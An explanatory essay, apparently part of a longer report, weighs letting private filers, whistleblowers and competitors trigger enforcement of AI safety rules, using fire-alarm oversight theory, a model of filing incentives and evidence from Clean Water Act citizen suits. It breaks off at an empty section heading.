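# Should private parties be able to trigger enforcement in AI safety regimes?

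## What does it mean for a private party to trigger enforcement?

Most laws that regulate companies leave enforcement to a government agency, which decides which companies to inspect, investigate and take to court. Some laws give outsiders part of that decision. In the United States, a group of steel producers can make the Commerce Department investigate the price of foreign steel. The U.S. Code's *Citizen suits* section on water pollution lets someone who lives beside a polluted river sue the factory upstream. A third-party trigger is a legal route by which someone other than the regulator or the regulated firm can start an enforcement step or push for one. The filer is whoever submits the report, petition or suit, and the target is the firm it is filed against. Lawmakers who write safety rules for artificial intelligence now have to decide which triggers, if any, to include.

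### How a regulator learns of violations

*Designing Bureaucratic Accountability* (Lupia and McCubbins, 1994) describes three ways a legislature can find out what its agencies are doing, and they apply equally well to an agency overseeing companies. The overseer can observe directly, which is reliable but takes time and staff. It can rely on the other party's own reports, but that party usually has the facts and may prefer to withhold them. Or it can listen to an informed third party, who does the work of monitoring but may have private reasons to mislead.

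More than a fifth of the inspections that the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) carried out in fiscal year 2025 began with a complaint. OSHA planned 13,962 of its 30,273 inspections that year, mostly by picking industries with known hazards such as heat or silica dust. The other 16,311 responded to specific events or information, including 6,664 prompted by complaints, 6,079 by referrals from other government bodies and other sources, and 909 by a death or catastrophe, which employers must report. These figures count inspections, not violations, so we can't tell from them how often the complainants were right.

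Political scientists' standard terms for these two approaches are "police patrol" and "fire alarm" oversight, from McCubbins and Schwartz's *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (1984). The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight Manual* (2026) still uses their definitions. In police patrol oversight, Congress acts on its own initiative and "examines a sample of executive-agency activities" to find violations and discourage new ones. One example is the yearly budget hearings, where members question agency heads. In fire alarm oversight, Congress does less of the examining itself and sets up procedures that let citizens and organised groups examine an agency's decisions, accuse the agency of departing from the law's goals, and seek a remedy from the agency, the courts or Congress. In the manual's example, from 2014, news outlets and an inspector general reported long waits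 for care at some government health facilities for veterans, and the deaths of veterans on the waiting lists, and Congress investigated and then legislated.

McCubbins and Schwartz were answering critics who thought the rarity of patrols showed that Congress was neglecting oversight. According to Bawn's summary of their reply in *Bureaucratic Accountability for Regulatory Decisions* (1994), Congress can count on interested groups to sound the alarm, and the prospect of an alarm alone deters some misbehaviour.

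A third-party trigger works like a fire alarm in congressional oversight, except that it alerts a regulator to a problem with a firm rather than Congress to a problem with an agency. Congress was always free to ignore an alarm, but many third-party triggers carry a duty to respond, a legal obligation on the regulator to review, answer or investigate the filing, often by a deadline.

The people who pull fire alarms have a stake in the result, a weakness that McCubbins's own later work takes up. Bawn points out that fire alarms are by definition groups that the decision affects, so their reports are not necessarily credible. They may also withhold information. In *Fire Alarms and Democratic Accountability*, Cameron and Gordon study the challengers and interest groups that inform voters about politicians, and find that the incentive to withhold information matters alongside whether anyone can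 verify it. *Delegation and the Regulation of Risk* argues that regulation becomes biased and inconsistent when politicians steer it by signals too coarse for the complexity of the field. That argument is about politicians and agencies, but frontier AI looks like a field of that kind.

### From a tip to a lawsuit

Triggers differ most in what the filing compels. The weakest is a tip that the agency may ignore. The US Federal Trade Commission, for example, collects fraud reports from consumers through a public website and uses them in its investigations, but does not resolve individual reports.

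The next kind of trigger is a report that the agency must review. The Clean Water Act, the main US law on water pollution, protects employees who start a proceeding under it or testify in one. A worker who believes an employer fired them for doing so can apply to the Secretary of Labor, who under the U.S. Code "shall cause such investigation to be made as he deems appropriate". The Secretary decides how thoroughly to investigate, but must always make findings of fact and issue an order.

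A petition with a deadline requires the agency to make a decision. For vehicle safety, the U.S. Code's *Petitions by interested persons for standards and enforcement* section gives the Secretary of Transportation 120 days to approve or deny a petition. The Secretary must then promptly begin a proceeding if the petition is approved, or publish the reasons if it is denied.

Some petitions go further and start a formal investigation. The U.S. Code's *Antidumping duties imposed* section and those that follow it let a domestic industry petition against dumping, the sale of imported goods at less than their fair value. The Commerce Department normally has 20 days to decide whether the petition alleges the necessary elements, with the evidence the petitioner could reasonably get, and whether the industry supports it. If both are true, the department "shall initiate an investigation". If not, the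 Code of Federal Regulations' *Determination of sufficiency of petition* requires it to dismiss the petition and tell the petitioner why in writing. The test is light because officials check the petition against sources readily available to them and leave it to the investigation to establish whether dumping occurred.

A citizen suit lets a private party enforce the law in court without going through the agency. Under the Clean Water Act, the filer runs the case, but must first give the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), the state and the alleged violator 60 days' notice, and cannot sue if the government is already diligently prosecuting the same violation in court. The Act also permits suits against the head of the EPA for failing to perform a nondiscretionary duty. Terris (1987), in *Environmentalists' Citizen Suits*, saw little new in suits against the agency, but considered it novel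 to sue a private polluter over a violation that had done the plaintiff only minimal harm, on the theory that the plaintiff was protecting the public.

Terris gives several reasons why a legislature would go that far, some from the legislative record and some by inference. Congress suspected that industry might co-opt the agencies, especially at state level, where a large employer can threaten to leave. It wanted strict enforcement instead of a system in which a company would explain its difficulties and get a few more years to comply. And neither the EPA nor the states had the staff to pursue every large polluter. Terris was not neutral, since his firm had brought 26 such suits in three years, but he also conceded the dangers. A plaintiff can use a suit as blackmail, because even a defendant who wins can face years of expense, and an incompetent plaintiff may lose a case that the agency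 would have won.

At the far end of the range, a private party can sue on the government's behalf for a share of the recovery, which lawyers call a qui tam suit. During the Civil War, Congress passed the False Claims Act, which allowed private people to bring such suits against contractors who had defrauded the government. By Terris's account, they could keep a fourth of the damages.

### Who may file, and what the filer gains

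The examples above show that how much a filing compels is only loosely connected to who may file it and what the filer gains. Arguments over private enforcement often treat the three as one, as if a strong trigger had to be one that anybody could use for profit.

| Trigger | Who may file | What the filer can gain |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud report to the Federal Trade Commission | Anyone | Nothing directly |
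| Retaliation complaint under the Clean Water Act | The employee or a representative, within 30 days | The job back, compensation and legal costs |
| Vehicle-safety petition | Any interested person | A proceeding, or published reasons for refusing one |
| Antidumping petition | Domestic producers, unions and trade associations, with enough of the industry behind them | A duty on competing imports |
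| Clean Water Act citizen suit | Anyone with an interest that the violation harms or may harm | An order to comply, penalties against the violator and perhaps legal costs, but no damages |
| False Claims Act suit | A private person suing for the government | A share of the recovery |

An antidumping petition compels a great deal, and Congress restricted who can use it. Supporters must account for at least 25 percent of domestic production of the product, and for more than half of the production of those who take a side. The U.S. Code lets "any interested person" file a vehicle-safety petition, but on its own that petition can force only an answer. Courts limit who can sue through standing, the requirement that a plaintiff have a certain kind of stake in the case before the court will hear it.

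Triggers also differ in what a private party gains by using them, and a strong trigger that pays badly may go unused. Under the Clean Water Act's fee-shifting rule, a court can order a losing defendant to pay the successful plaintiff's legal costs if it finds an award appropriate. Even so, Terris estimated that his firm had put more than $1,000,000 of lawyers' time, at $75 an hour, into its 26 suits and had recovered almost $50,000. Most of those cases were still unresolved, so the firm may have recovered more later, but few firms could have waited that long.

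A filer can also gain from a case without winning it. A pending case costs the target money and takes up its time whatever the outcome. This is called the investigation effect, and a filer who competes with the target may want it.

### The people who file

People harmed by a product or a factory know the harm first-hand but often know little about its cause. They want the harm stopped or compensated. Bawn would class most of them as an unorganised interest, which must invest in learning before it can understand a technical decision and has no reputation to lose if it gets the facts wrong.

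Advocacy groups have the expertise, and they have something to lose from a false report because they expect to deal with the same officials again. Their preferences tend to be more extreme than the regulator's, in either direction, which Bawn expects of any group that stands to win or lose from regulation. Seifter (2018) found that watchdog groups follow state agencies less closely than federal ones, and that a shrinking state press does not make up the difference. This matters for AI because some of the first safety laws, such as California's SB 53, are state laws.

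Employees see problems that stay inside the company, such as failed tests, security lapses and gaps between what it promised publicly and what it did. In its discussion of whistleblowers, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) cites a 2024 open letter in which several current and former employees of leading AI companies asked for a "right to warn" the public. The report considers whether to protect contractors too a central question, since wider coverage may bring more accountability but also costs more. Employees' motives are harder to generalise about. Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, studied whistleblowers' motives in cases from 15 industries between 1978 and 2020, and supported financial rewards, legal protection and anonymous reporting. All of their cases involve people who spoke up, so they are a better guide to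 how whistleblowing unfolds than to how many colleagues stayed silent.

Under the European Union's AI Act, "downstream providers" can complain to the EU's AI Office when they suspect that the maker of a general-purpose model has infringed the Act (*Regulating AI Agents*, 2026). These are firms that build products on another company's model. Such a firm may know the model's faults well from constant use without knowing how the developer trained or tested it. It wants a product that works, but it may not want a dispute with its supplier.

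The last group is competitors, who understand the technology well enough to assess a rival's safety claims. They also benefit if the rival has to stop and answer questions, whether or not the accusation is true. A strategic filing is one made mainly to harm a rival rather than to address the violation it alleges.

A biased filer can still be useful. Lupia and McCubbins observe that anyone who sends a report could lie, but not everyone has a motive to. In their model, as Bawn summarises it, a source can be credible because making the report took effort or money, because lying carries a penalty, or because the source is known to want what the overseer wants. A regulator also usually knows a filer's interests. In Bawn's example, Congress is more certain of what the Sierra Club (an environmental group) and the National Coal Association want on air quality than of the exact effects of current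 policy.

### What there is to trigger in AI safety

AI safety rules apply mainly to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. Many proposals and some laws require a developer to publish a safety framework, a document that sets out which severe risks the developer tests for and what it will do if a model turns out to be dangerous. Incident reporting means telling an authority when an AI system has caused serious harm or come close to it. In an audit, an independent party checks whether the developer has followed its framework. Compute oversight means monitoring or restricting the chips, data centres and training runs behind advanced AI.

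An outsider might spot a breach of any of these, such as a broken promise in a framework or a data centre that its owner never declared. What they can do about it depends on how the rules are written. The EU's AI Act allows complaints but, as *Regulating AI Agents* notes, contains no private right of action, so it gives private persons no statutory right to sue over a breach. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (2026), a study of AI policy instruments, warns that an order can establish oversight but leave the complaint route to a later instrument. It advises policymakers to state which mechanism will enforce each recommendation and who can invoke that mechanism.

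Should private parties be able to trigger enforcement in an AI safety regime, and if so, which ones, with how much power and for what reward? Much depends on how often their filings would alert regulators to violations they would otherwise miss, and whether that would justify the time regulators and blameless targets would lose to the other filings. The AI laws are too new to provide enough evidence on their own, but there are decades of filings to draw on in pollution, medicines, trade and fraud.

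## When do private filers help a regulator, and when do they harm it?

Economists have argued since the 1970s about how much law enforcement to leave to private parties. Becker and Stigler (1974), in *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers*, proposed privatising it, including criminal prosecutions. Under their plan, as described in *The Private Enforcement of Law* (Landes and Posner, 1974), private individuals and firms would investigate violations and bring the cases. Enforcers would keep the whole fine if they won and repay the defendant's legal expenses if they lost. Part of the appeal was that this would remove a motive for bribery. An official usually gains less from a conviction than the offender stands to lose, so both can profit from a bribe, whereas an enforcer who keeps the fine has no reason to accept a smaller bribe.

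Landes and Posner point out that for centuries England had no public prosecutors, and the authorities paid bounties for convictions and split fines with whoever had caught the offender. England gave up this system during the nineteenth century.

### What private filers add

The modern case for private enforcement still rests largely on the two weaknesses that Terris described in public agencies, thin staffing and capture (a regulator's tendency to serve the industry it regulates). Stephenson (2005), in *Public Regulation of Private Enforcement*, adds that people affected by a firm's conduct often notice violations an agency would miss, and that private suits free the agency to work on violations that nobody else has the means or motive to pursue. Such suits can also embarrass a lax agency into acting. Stephenson cites a study of nuclear power companies which found that higher lobbying spending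 made enforcement action by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission significantly less likely.

An agency can also enforce a law weakly because its political superiors tell it to. In *Private Enforcement in Administrative Courts*, Sant'Ambrogio (2019) argues that presidential administrations increasingly use their control over enforcement to roll back laws they cannot get Congress to repeal. On this view, stronger procedural rights for private parties inside agencies would make that harder to do quietly.

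Private plaintiffs sometimes also invent better methods. In American housing cases, they pioneered the use of "testers", two similarly qualified applicants, usually one white and one from a minority group, who apply for the same home to reveal any difference in treatment. Government agencies later adopted the technique.

Competitors are the hardest group to assess because they have both knowledge and self-interest. In *Private v. public antitrust enforcement*, McAfee, Mialon and Mialon (2008) model this trade-off in antitrust suits.

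### Why rewards can produce too much enforcement

Landes and Posner replied to Becker and Stigler that private enforcers who keep the fine will enforce too much. Suppose a violation causes $1,000 of harm. If officials caught every violator, a $1,000 fine would be about right. They could save money by catching one violator in ten and fining that one $10,000, because a would-be violator would still expect to pay $1,000 on average. But a private enforcer earns $10,000 for each violator caught, so it spends more on catching them and uses up the resources that the legislature raised the fine to save.

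Landes and Posner compare private enforcers with an ideal public agency, and they admit that a comparison with actual agencies might come out differently. Their argument also doesn't hold when the violator is obvious. The victim of a broken contract knows who broke it, so a reward can't draw anyone into a wasteful search. On that reasoning, rewards would cause less waste when a developer breaks a promise in its published safety framework than when it conducts a secret training run.

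They saw signs that governments understood the danger. The US tax authority paid informers at most 10 percent of the extra tax their tips brought in. That cap makes little sense if the aim is to collect as much tax as possible, but it does make sense as a way to limit tips.

Private enforcers also lack a public agency's freedom to ignore harmless breaches. Legislatures write rules that forbid more than they intend, because precisely tailored rules take too much work to write and open loopholes. Officials then compensate by enforcing the rules selectively. Police overlook minor traffic offences, for example, and building inspectors skip provisions that would stop new construction in cities. A private enforcer would pursue every breach it could profit from pursuing. This objection deserves some weight for AI safety, where early rules will probably be broad because nobody can yet say exactly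 which conduct is dangerous.

### The costs and benefits that a filer ignores

Shavell's *The Level of Litigation* (1999) explains why there can be too few private suits as well as too many. When deciding whether to sue, a plaintiff ignores the legal costs that the suit imposes on everyone else and the effect of suits on how careful potential defendants are.

His simplest examples show each error. Suppose a suit costs each side $125, and a firm could prevent a $100 harm by spending $1. No victim will spend $125 to recover $100, so the firm has no reason to spend the $1, and the harm occurs. If victims were willing to sue, the firm would spend the $1, and there would be no harm and no suits. Now suppose the harm is $500 and the firm can do nothing to prevent it. Victims will spend $125 to collect $500, and the two sides together will spend $250 on legal costs without preventing any harm.

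The state can discourage excessive suits by charging people to sue, or encourage suits when there are too few by subsidising them. In one of Shavell's examples, a suit costs the victim $5,000 and society $16,000 in total, including the victim's and the courts' costs. When precautions do little to reduce accidents, a suit is worth its cost to society only if the harm is at least $22,888, so Shavell would add a fee of $17,888. When precautions work very well, the threshold drops to $1,151, and the state should instead pay victims $3,849 to sue. Whether to encourage or discourage filers therefore depends heavily on how much the target could have done to prevent the harm.

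Private suits can do harm beyond legal expenses. Stephenson describes how many private suits can divert an agency from its own priorities, because it must either let a suit proceed or bring its own case. Firms may also stop helping regulators write clear standards if plaintiffs later use those standards against them, as happened with nursing-home rules that the industry had helped develop. AI developers have a similar incentive to keep their safety frameworks vague.

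A private case can also change the law for everyone. In *Rethinking the Key Role of Private Antitrust Enforcement*, Lancieri (2026) coded all 474 of the Supreme Court's antitrust decisions over 130 years. He found that almost all the decisions that significantly changed the law after the mid-1970s arose from private suits, and that Justices opposed to enforcement had used these suits to reshape competition policy. He still considers private suits irreplaceable in antitrust.

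### A rule for when someone files

In Landes and Posner's model, an enforcer earns money only by winning. But a competitor may gain simply because a case is pending, so a rule for predicting who will file needs to include that gain separately.

Let *q* be the chance that the agency or court acts on a filing, *W* the filer's gain if it does, *D* the filer's gain from the investigation effect alone, and *c* the cost of filing. The filer gets *D* in any case and *W* only with probability *q*, so it files when

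*qW + D > c*

The same condition can be written as *q > (c − D)/W*, which gives the weakest case still worth filing. As *D* rises, weaker cases become worthwhile. Once *D* is larger than *c*, the filer will submit even a case it knows is hopeless. *D* can include money as well as delay, since some plaintiffs sue hoping the target will pay them to drop the case.

The figures in the two illustrations below are invented.

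*Illustration 1. A drug maker delays a rival.* A company earns $2 million a day more from a medicine while no cheaper copy is on sale. It petitions the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines, to require more tests of a rival's copy, and the approval waits 30 days while officials consider the petition. The delay is worth $60 million to the company (*D*), which is 120 times the petition's $500,000 cost (*c*), so filing is profitable even if *q* is zero. Even if the company gave the petition only a 1 percent chance of causing the 30-day delay, the expected gain would be $600,000, still more than the cost.

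*Illustration 2: an advocacy group sues a polluter.* The group gains almost nothing from the polluter's inconvenience, so *D* is near zero. The suit costs $100,000, which the court will make the polluter repay if the group wins. The group values a win at $25,000. Because it bears the cost only if it loses, it sues only when *qW > (1 − q)c*, which means its chance of winning must be above 80 percent. Without fee shifting it would never sue, since even a certain win would leave it $75,000 worse off.

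A regulator can learn something from the group's decision to file, because the group would not have filed a weak case. It learns almost nothing from the drug maker's decision. Lupia and McCubbins were right that a costly report can be more credible than a cheap one, but the cost has to be large compared with what the filer would gain from a false report. In the first illustration, half a million dollars is a lot to spend on a petition but is no evidence of sincerity.

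### What the rule predicts

If the rule is roughly right, agencies should reject a larger share of filings where *D* is larger. The fairest test compares the target's competitors with other filers who use the same procedure. A high denial rate alone is weaker evidence, because a captured or overworked agency would also reject good filings. FDA petitions and antidumping petitions offer the best tests, since competitors file both kinds.

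Rewards should raise the number of filings. Suppose reporting would cost an employee $200,000 in lost pay and legal fees, and the employee has nothing to gain from the investigation itself. With a $1 million reward, reporting is worthwhile if the chance of success is above 20 percent. A $2 million reward lowers that threshold to 10 percent. Some of the extra reports will therefore be weak, but others will come from people with strong evidence and a great deal to lose. Someone with an 80 percent chance of success and $900,000 at stake would report for the larger reward but not the smaller one. This calculation doesn't show which group is bigger, so the record of paid informants matters.

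Screening should matter most where *D* is large, but not every kind of screening will help. Rejecting more weak petitions lowers *q*, which does not matter to the drug maker in the first illustration. A modest filing fee would not stop it either. With a non-refundable fee of $50,000, its petition would still be very profitable, but the advocacy group would never sue again, because even a certain win would bring it less than the fee. To deter the drug maker with a fee alone, the government would have to charge more than $59.5 million.

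Reducing *D* would be easier. Even if the FDA dealt with the petition in one day instead of 30, the delay would still be worth $2 million, four times the cost of filing. But if the agency kept processing the rival's application while it read the petition, the gain from delay would disappear.

### Who should do the screening

Stephenson proposes that Congress let the agency that administers a law create, limit or abolish private suits under it. Congress could make either allowing or barring such suits the default, and the agency would make changes through its normal public rulemaking, subject to review by the courts. The agency knows better than Congress or a judge whether a law is enforced too little or too much, and it can change course if it is wrong. Stephenson makes an exception for suits against the agency, since it would be absurd to let an agency decide whether anyone may sue it for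 neglecting its duties.

The main objection to agency control over private enforcement is that private enforcement exists partly to guard against captured agencies. Engstrom (2013) writes in *Agencies as Litigation Gatekeepers* that giving those agencies control "risks returning the fox to the henhouse". An agency may also lack the capacity to judge which cases have merit. Engstrom still thinks agency control is more promising in many ways than standard reforms such as caps on damages, provided lawmakers design it with these failures in mind. One variation is to let the agency block or support individual cases instead of ruling on a whole class of them. For strategic filings, the agency would have to act before the target had suffered most of the delay.

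Part of Stephenson's proposal has since lost its legal basis. He wanted courts to let the agency decide whether to allow private suits when a law is ambiguous, by analogy with the *Chevron* doctrine, under which courts deferred to agencies' readings of unclear statutes. The Supreme Court has overturned *Chevron*, as *The Beleaguered Sovereign* (2025) recounts, and has also cut back private rights of action and made standing harder to establish. A legislature that wants an AI regulator to control private suits should say so in the statute.

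### What the rule leaves out

The rule treats each filing as a single event, but many filers expect to file again. Stephenson notes that private parties are less likely than agencies to appear repeatedly before the same courts, and so have less reason to protect a reputation for bringing sound cases. For advocacy groups that file often, *c* understates the harm a bad case does to them. Repeated dealings with a potential target can also deter people from filing even an excellent case, as when a downstream provider depends on its supplier.

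Ideology can make *W* very large without any payment. If the advocacy group in the second illustration valued a win at $400,000 instead of $25,000, it would sue whenever its chance of winning was above 20 percent. Filing can also bring a group publicity and new members whether or not it wins, so *D* is not always near zero for filers with no commercial interest. But people who all want the same violation stopped may each wait for someone else to pay for the case.

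The rule is also based only on actual filings, so it leaves out the violations that firms avoid because they fear a filing. A trigger that nobody uses may be useless, or it may deter violations so well that there is nothing to report.

For AI, the most serious omission is harm too large for anyone to pay for. Polinsky (1979), in *Private Versus Public Enforcement of Fines*, showed that Landes and Posner's conclusion can reverse when a violation does enough damage. A fine can't exceed what the violator owns. If the damage is very large, it is worth deterring nearly everyone, which takes intensive enforcement and leaves few violators to fine. Private enforcers funded by fines would lose money at that level, so they enforce too little, even if their costs are lower than the government's. A public agency can sustain that level of enforcement because it can operate at a loss.

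An AI developer that caused a catastrophe likewise could not pay more than it had, so a share of its penalty would poorly reflect the value of an early warning. Polinsky found that the government can sometimes fix the shortfall by paying competing private enforcers an amount different from the fine. For the worst AI risks, that would mean basing an informant's reward on the harm prevented and paying it from public funds.

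## Do environmental citizen suits improve compliance?

An environmental group gains little from just inconveniencing a factory, so under the filing rule it should sue only when it has a good chance of winning. Lawsuits under the Clean Water Act provide a test of that prediction. Private groups have used the Act's citizen-suit provision, section 505, since the 1970s, and researchers have counted who sued, where, and how often they won. The effect of these suits on water quality, which Congress wanted to improve, has been much harder to measure.

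### From a discharge report to a judgment

A Clean Water Act case often starts with the polluter's own discharge reports. A factory or sewage plant that discharges into a river needs a permit, which limits how much of each pollutant it can release. The operator must sample the discharge and report the results, which anyone can read. Liability is strict, so a reported figure above the limit is a violation whatever caused it. Courts have generally treated the reports as admissions by the operator, and often as conclusive proof of liability.

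Public reports make a case cheap to prepare and likely to succeed. But the regulator could often have read the same information itself, so the filer mainly contributes the decision to prosecute. Adelman and Reilly-Diakun (2021), in *Environmental Citizen Suits and the Inequities of Races to the Top*, credit the reporting rules with making it relatively easy for groups to enforce permits. Their search of court documents, covering 2001 to 2016, found 784 suits against alleged polluters under the Clean Water Act, but only 148 under the Clean Air Act.

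The 60-day notice gives the government time to take over the case and the company time to fix the problem, which can end the case. In *Gwaltney of Smithfield v. Chesapeake Bay Foundation* (1987), the Supreme Court considered a Virginia meat-packing plant whose last reported violation had occurred a few weeks before the suit. The Clean Water Act lets citizens sue anyone "alleged to be in violation", and the Court read the present tense to mean that they can't sue over wholly past violations. They must allege in good faith that the violations are continuing or intermittent. This rule removes stale cases, but it also lets a company break its permit for years and avoid a citizen suit by complying before the suit is filed. The EPA can still seek penalties for the past violations.

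Most notices never become lawsuits. Gardner (2025), in *Organized Interests in Private Enforcement*, matched the EPA's database of notices for 2003 to 2012 to federal court records. Of the 2,907 notices in the analysis, 1,108 led to a suit. Notices that didn't lead to a suit weren't necessarily weak, since many companies settle before the group files.

Private parties also cannot sue while the government is diligently prosecuting the same violation. Without the word "diligently", a company could protect itself by arranging a friendly prosecution. In 1992 Friends of the Earth, an environmental group, notified Laidlaw Environmental Services, which ran a hazardous-waste incinerator in South Carolina, that it planned to sue. Laidlaw asked the state to sue it first, drafted the state's complaint and paid the filing fee. The company and the state settled for $100,000 on the last day before the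 group could sue. A federal judge decided that this was not diligent prosecution and let the group's case go ahead. The bar prevents duplicate suits, but courts must be willing to examine the government's case to identify sham prosecutions.

A group that wins can get an injunction, a court order to comply. The judge can also impose penalties, now more than $60,000 a day for each violation, but the money goes to the US Treasury. Gardner recounts that supporters of the 1972 bill wanted citizens to keep a share of the penalties, as in a qui tam suit, but Congress left that out. A group that loses pays its own lawyers, but usually pays the defendant's only if the suit was frivolous.

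On paper, nobody profits from section 505, and the people most likely to use it are those who want a violation stopped. But in a settlement, a company can agree to pay for things that a court would not award. When the parties ask a court to approve a settlement, the Justice Department and the EPA get 45 days to review it, but they get no such review of a private deal made before anyone sues.

### Standing in federal court

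A plaintiff in federal court must have standing to sue, even with conclusive evidence of a violation. Under *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife* (1992), the plaintiff must show a concrete injury that has happened or is imminent, that the defendant's conduct caused it, and that a ruling would probably remedy it. The plaintiffs objected to a rule that exempted American-funded projects abroad from consultation about endangered species. Two of their members had visited Egypt and Sri Lanka and intended to return to see the animals there. The Court held that such "some day" intentions were not enough without concrete plans. Justice Kennedy, concurring, accepted that it might seem trivial to require the two women to buy airline tickets. Gardner notes that large groups adapted by choosing cases in which standing was easier to show, or by buying the ticket, while small groups and individuals found it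 harder.

The Supreme Court's 2000 decision in Laidlaw made it easier for people who live near pollution to establish standing to sue. Laidlaw's incinerator had exceeded its mercury limit 489 times, but the trial judge found no proven harm to the river. Local residents testified that they had stopped fishing, swimming or picnicking there because they feared the discharges. The Court held that standing requires injury to the plaintiff, not to the environment, and that a reasonable fear that changes the plaintiff's behaviour is enough. It also held that penalties paid to the Treasury can remedy that injury by deterring further violations. Justice Scalia objected in dissent that such a plaintiff acts as a "self-appointed mini-EPA". Because a group can win without showing that any water got dirtier, the number of successful suits is a poor measure of pollution.

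In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), the Supreme Court limited Congress's power to let private parties sue. A credit-reporting company had wrongly flagged 8,185 people as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers. Only the 1,853 whose reports had gone to outside businesses could sue over the false alerts. The Court held that the others had suffered no concrete harm, even though the company had broken the law. It gave the example of a polluting factory. Congress may let a Maine landowner sue if the factory pollutes their land, but not someone in Hawaii who only wants the factory to obey the law.

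Standing therefore depends on a filer's exposure to harm, not the quality of their evidence. An expert on the other side of the country may understand a violation best but have no right to sue. *TransUnion* also held that a risk of future harm doesn't by itself support a claim for damages, although a sufficiently imminent and substantial risk can support an injunction. That would matter for AI safety rules, which mostly concern harm that hasn't happened yet. State courts can apply looser standing tests.

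### Who sues, and where

Citizen suits against polluters are rare. Adelman and Reilly-Diakun used Justice Department records of environmental litigation from 2001 to 2016, which yielded 5,612 cases after they removed duplicates and abandoned cases. They filled gaps in the records with a sample of complaints from a commercial legal database. They also count challenges to government decisions as citizen suits, and by that definition only about 18 percent of the suits sought to enforce the law against private parties. They found 784 Clean Water Act suits, about 49 a year, in a country with roughly 19,000 facilities holding discharge permits. State and federal agencies took about 10,500 enforcement actions under the same programme, about 13 for each citizen suit.

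The suits are also concentrated in a few states. In the sample, California and Washington accounted for about 40 percent of the suits against private parties. One organisation, the California Sportfishing Protection Alliance, brought about 40 percent of California's, and two groups brought three-quarters of Washington's. Texas and Louisiana have far more industry than Washington but far less litigation under the pollution laws. Adelman and Reilly-Diakun conclude that citizen suits widen the gap between states with strict environmental programmes and states with lax ones, although Congress meant the suits to make up for lax enforcement.

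Gardner's explanation is that suits depend on the presence of groups able to bring them. The study uses 31,390 observations, each covering one county in one year, to compare places with few and many environmental nonprofits, controlling for factors such as population, the number of permitted facilities and the ideology of the judges. The chance that someone in a given county sends a notice in a given year rises from about 3.8 percent in a state with 81 groups to 5.5 percent in one with 1,094, an increase of about 45 percent, although Gardner puts it at 70 percent. In areas with conservative appeals courts, having more groups made no difference to the number of notices. States with many groups may also differ in ways that the controls miss, but the overall result is consistent with the map, where Indiana, the Carolinas and Louisiana have some of the heaviest discharges in the country and few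 notices.

*Reevaluating Environmental Citizen Suits in Theory and Practice* (Adelman and Glicksman, 2020) found the same geographic pattern in suits under two other laws, the National Environmental Policy Act and the Endangered Species Act. Most of these suits target federal agencies, and plaintiffs filed them overwhelmingly where public concern about the environment was highest. More than 100,000 federal actions a year were potentially open to challenge, and courts issued about 130 orders a year in response to suits. Plaintiffs won roughly a third of the time.

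There is better evidence that suits respond to changes in enforcement over time. Adelman and Reilly-Diakun cite one count in which notices of environmental citizen suits rose from 6 in 1981 to 178 in 1984. The increase came after the number of cases that the EPA referred to the Justice Department fell from 184 in 1979 to 47 in 1982. But referrals recovered to 199 in 1983, so notices kept rising even after the EPA had resumed referring cases at its earlier rate. The law firm Frantz Ward, in *Citizen Suits Surge Amid Regulatory Rollbacks*, reports another increase in suits as federal and state agencies again change their priorities.

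### Do suits add to public enforcement or replace it?

If an agency eases off whenever a private group sues, the suit may add little. A suit's effect is hard to isolate, because groups may choose plants that the agency is neglecting, or plants so bad that everyone pursues them. Langpap and Shimshack (2010), in *Private citizen suits and public enforcement*, tried to isolate it using data that included 54 Clean Water Act suits against publicly owned sewage treatment works. They used characteristics of the courts as instruments, meaning factors that make a suit more or less likely but should not otherwise affect how regulators treat a plant.

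They found that citizen suits led the government to inspect the plants more but impose significantly fewer sanctions. An earlier model, in Langpap's *Pollution abatement with limited enforcement power and citizen suits* (2007), had suggested a reason for the drop in sanctions. In that model, a regulator relies more on citizen suits as the penalty it expects from them rises.

Fewer agency sanctions are not necessarily a loss if, as Stephenson argues, private suits free the agency for other work. But a group's suit adds less to deterrence than its penalties and orders would suggest, because the government would have imposed some of them anyway. The result also depends on the assumption that courts affect agencies only through citizen suits. That assumption may be wrong, because an agency that expects unsympathetic judges may also seek fewer sanctions. The result also might not apply to private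 companies, because a regulator may be unusually willing to let someone else penalise a town's sewage works.

Gardner found that in states with many groups, notices were somewhat more common where the EPA had identified fewer violations, which suggests that the groups were filling gaps left by the EPA. But sending a notice takes few resources. Experienced groups were much more likely to follow a notice with a lawsuit where the EPA had already imposed penalties, and so had done some of the work. People and organisations that sent only one notice were no more likely to sue in those cases.

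The same data fit poorly with the idea that repeat filers protect their reputations by choosing strong cases. Gardner estimates that the most experienced plaintiffs sue after about 56 percent of their notices and win about 50 percent of those suits, counting settlements as wins. One-time plaintiffs sue after about 32 percent of their notices and win about 70 percent of their suits. The advocacy group in the invented example above needed a chance of winning over 80 percent for filing to make sense. Real groups evidently accept worse odds, which suggests that they value winning highly, learn something useful from a loss, or gain from a case in ways that the Act did not intend.

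*Citizen Enforcement and Sanitary Sewer Overflows in California* (Green Nylen, Sherman and colleagues, 2016) directly examined whether citizen enforcement duplicated government enforcement. It identified 90 citizen enforcement actions over spills from sewer pipes between 1996 and mid-2015, involving 88 of the state's 1,093 sewer systems. About a third of those systems also faced formal government enforcement within two years before or after the citizen action, sometimes in a joint case. In 21 of the citizen actions, the government acted separately during that four-year window. When the citizens started, 12 of these 21 actions had no overlap with earlier government enforcement. Once later government enforcement is counted, 9 of the 21 overlapped heavily in the violations they covered. Regulators often acted after the citizens did, but the timing doesn't show whether the citizens prompted them.

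Suits against an agency can divert it more seriously. Under the Endangered Species Act, anyone can petition the government to protect a species, and the agency must respond by a deadline. Adelman and Reilly-Diakun describe a 2017 report in which the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, counted 141 suits over missed deadlines between 2005 and 2015. The office also found that the US Fish and Wildlife Service had delayed other legal duties to comply with the resulting settlements. Adelman and Reilly-Diakun also describe a 2010 study by Biber and Brosi, which suggests that the diversion had some benefit, because the species that citizens sued over were under greater threat, on average, than those that nobody had sued over.

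### The case that suits are a business

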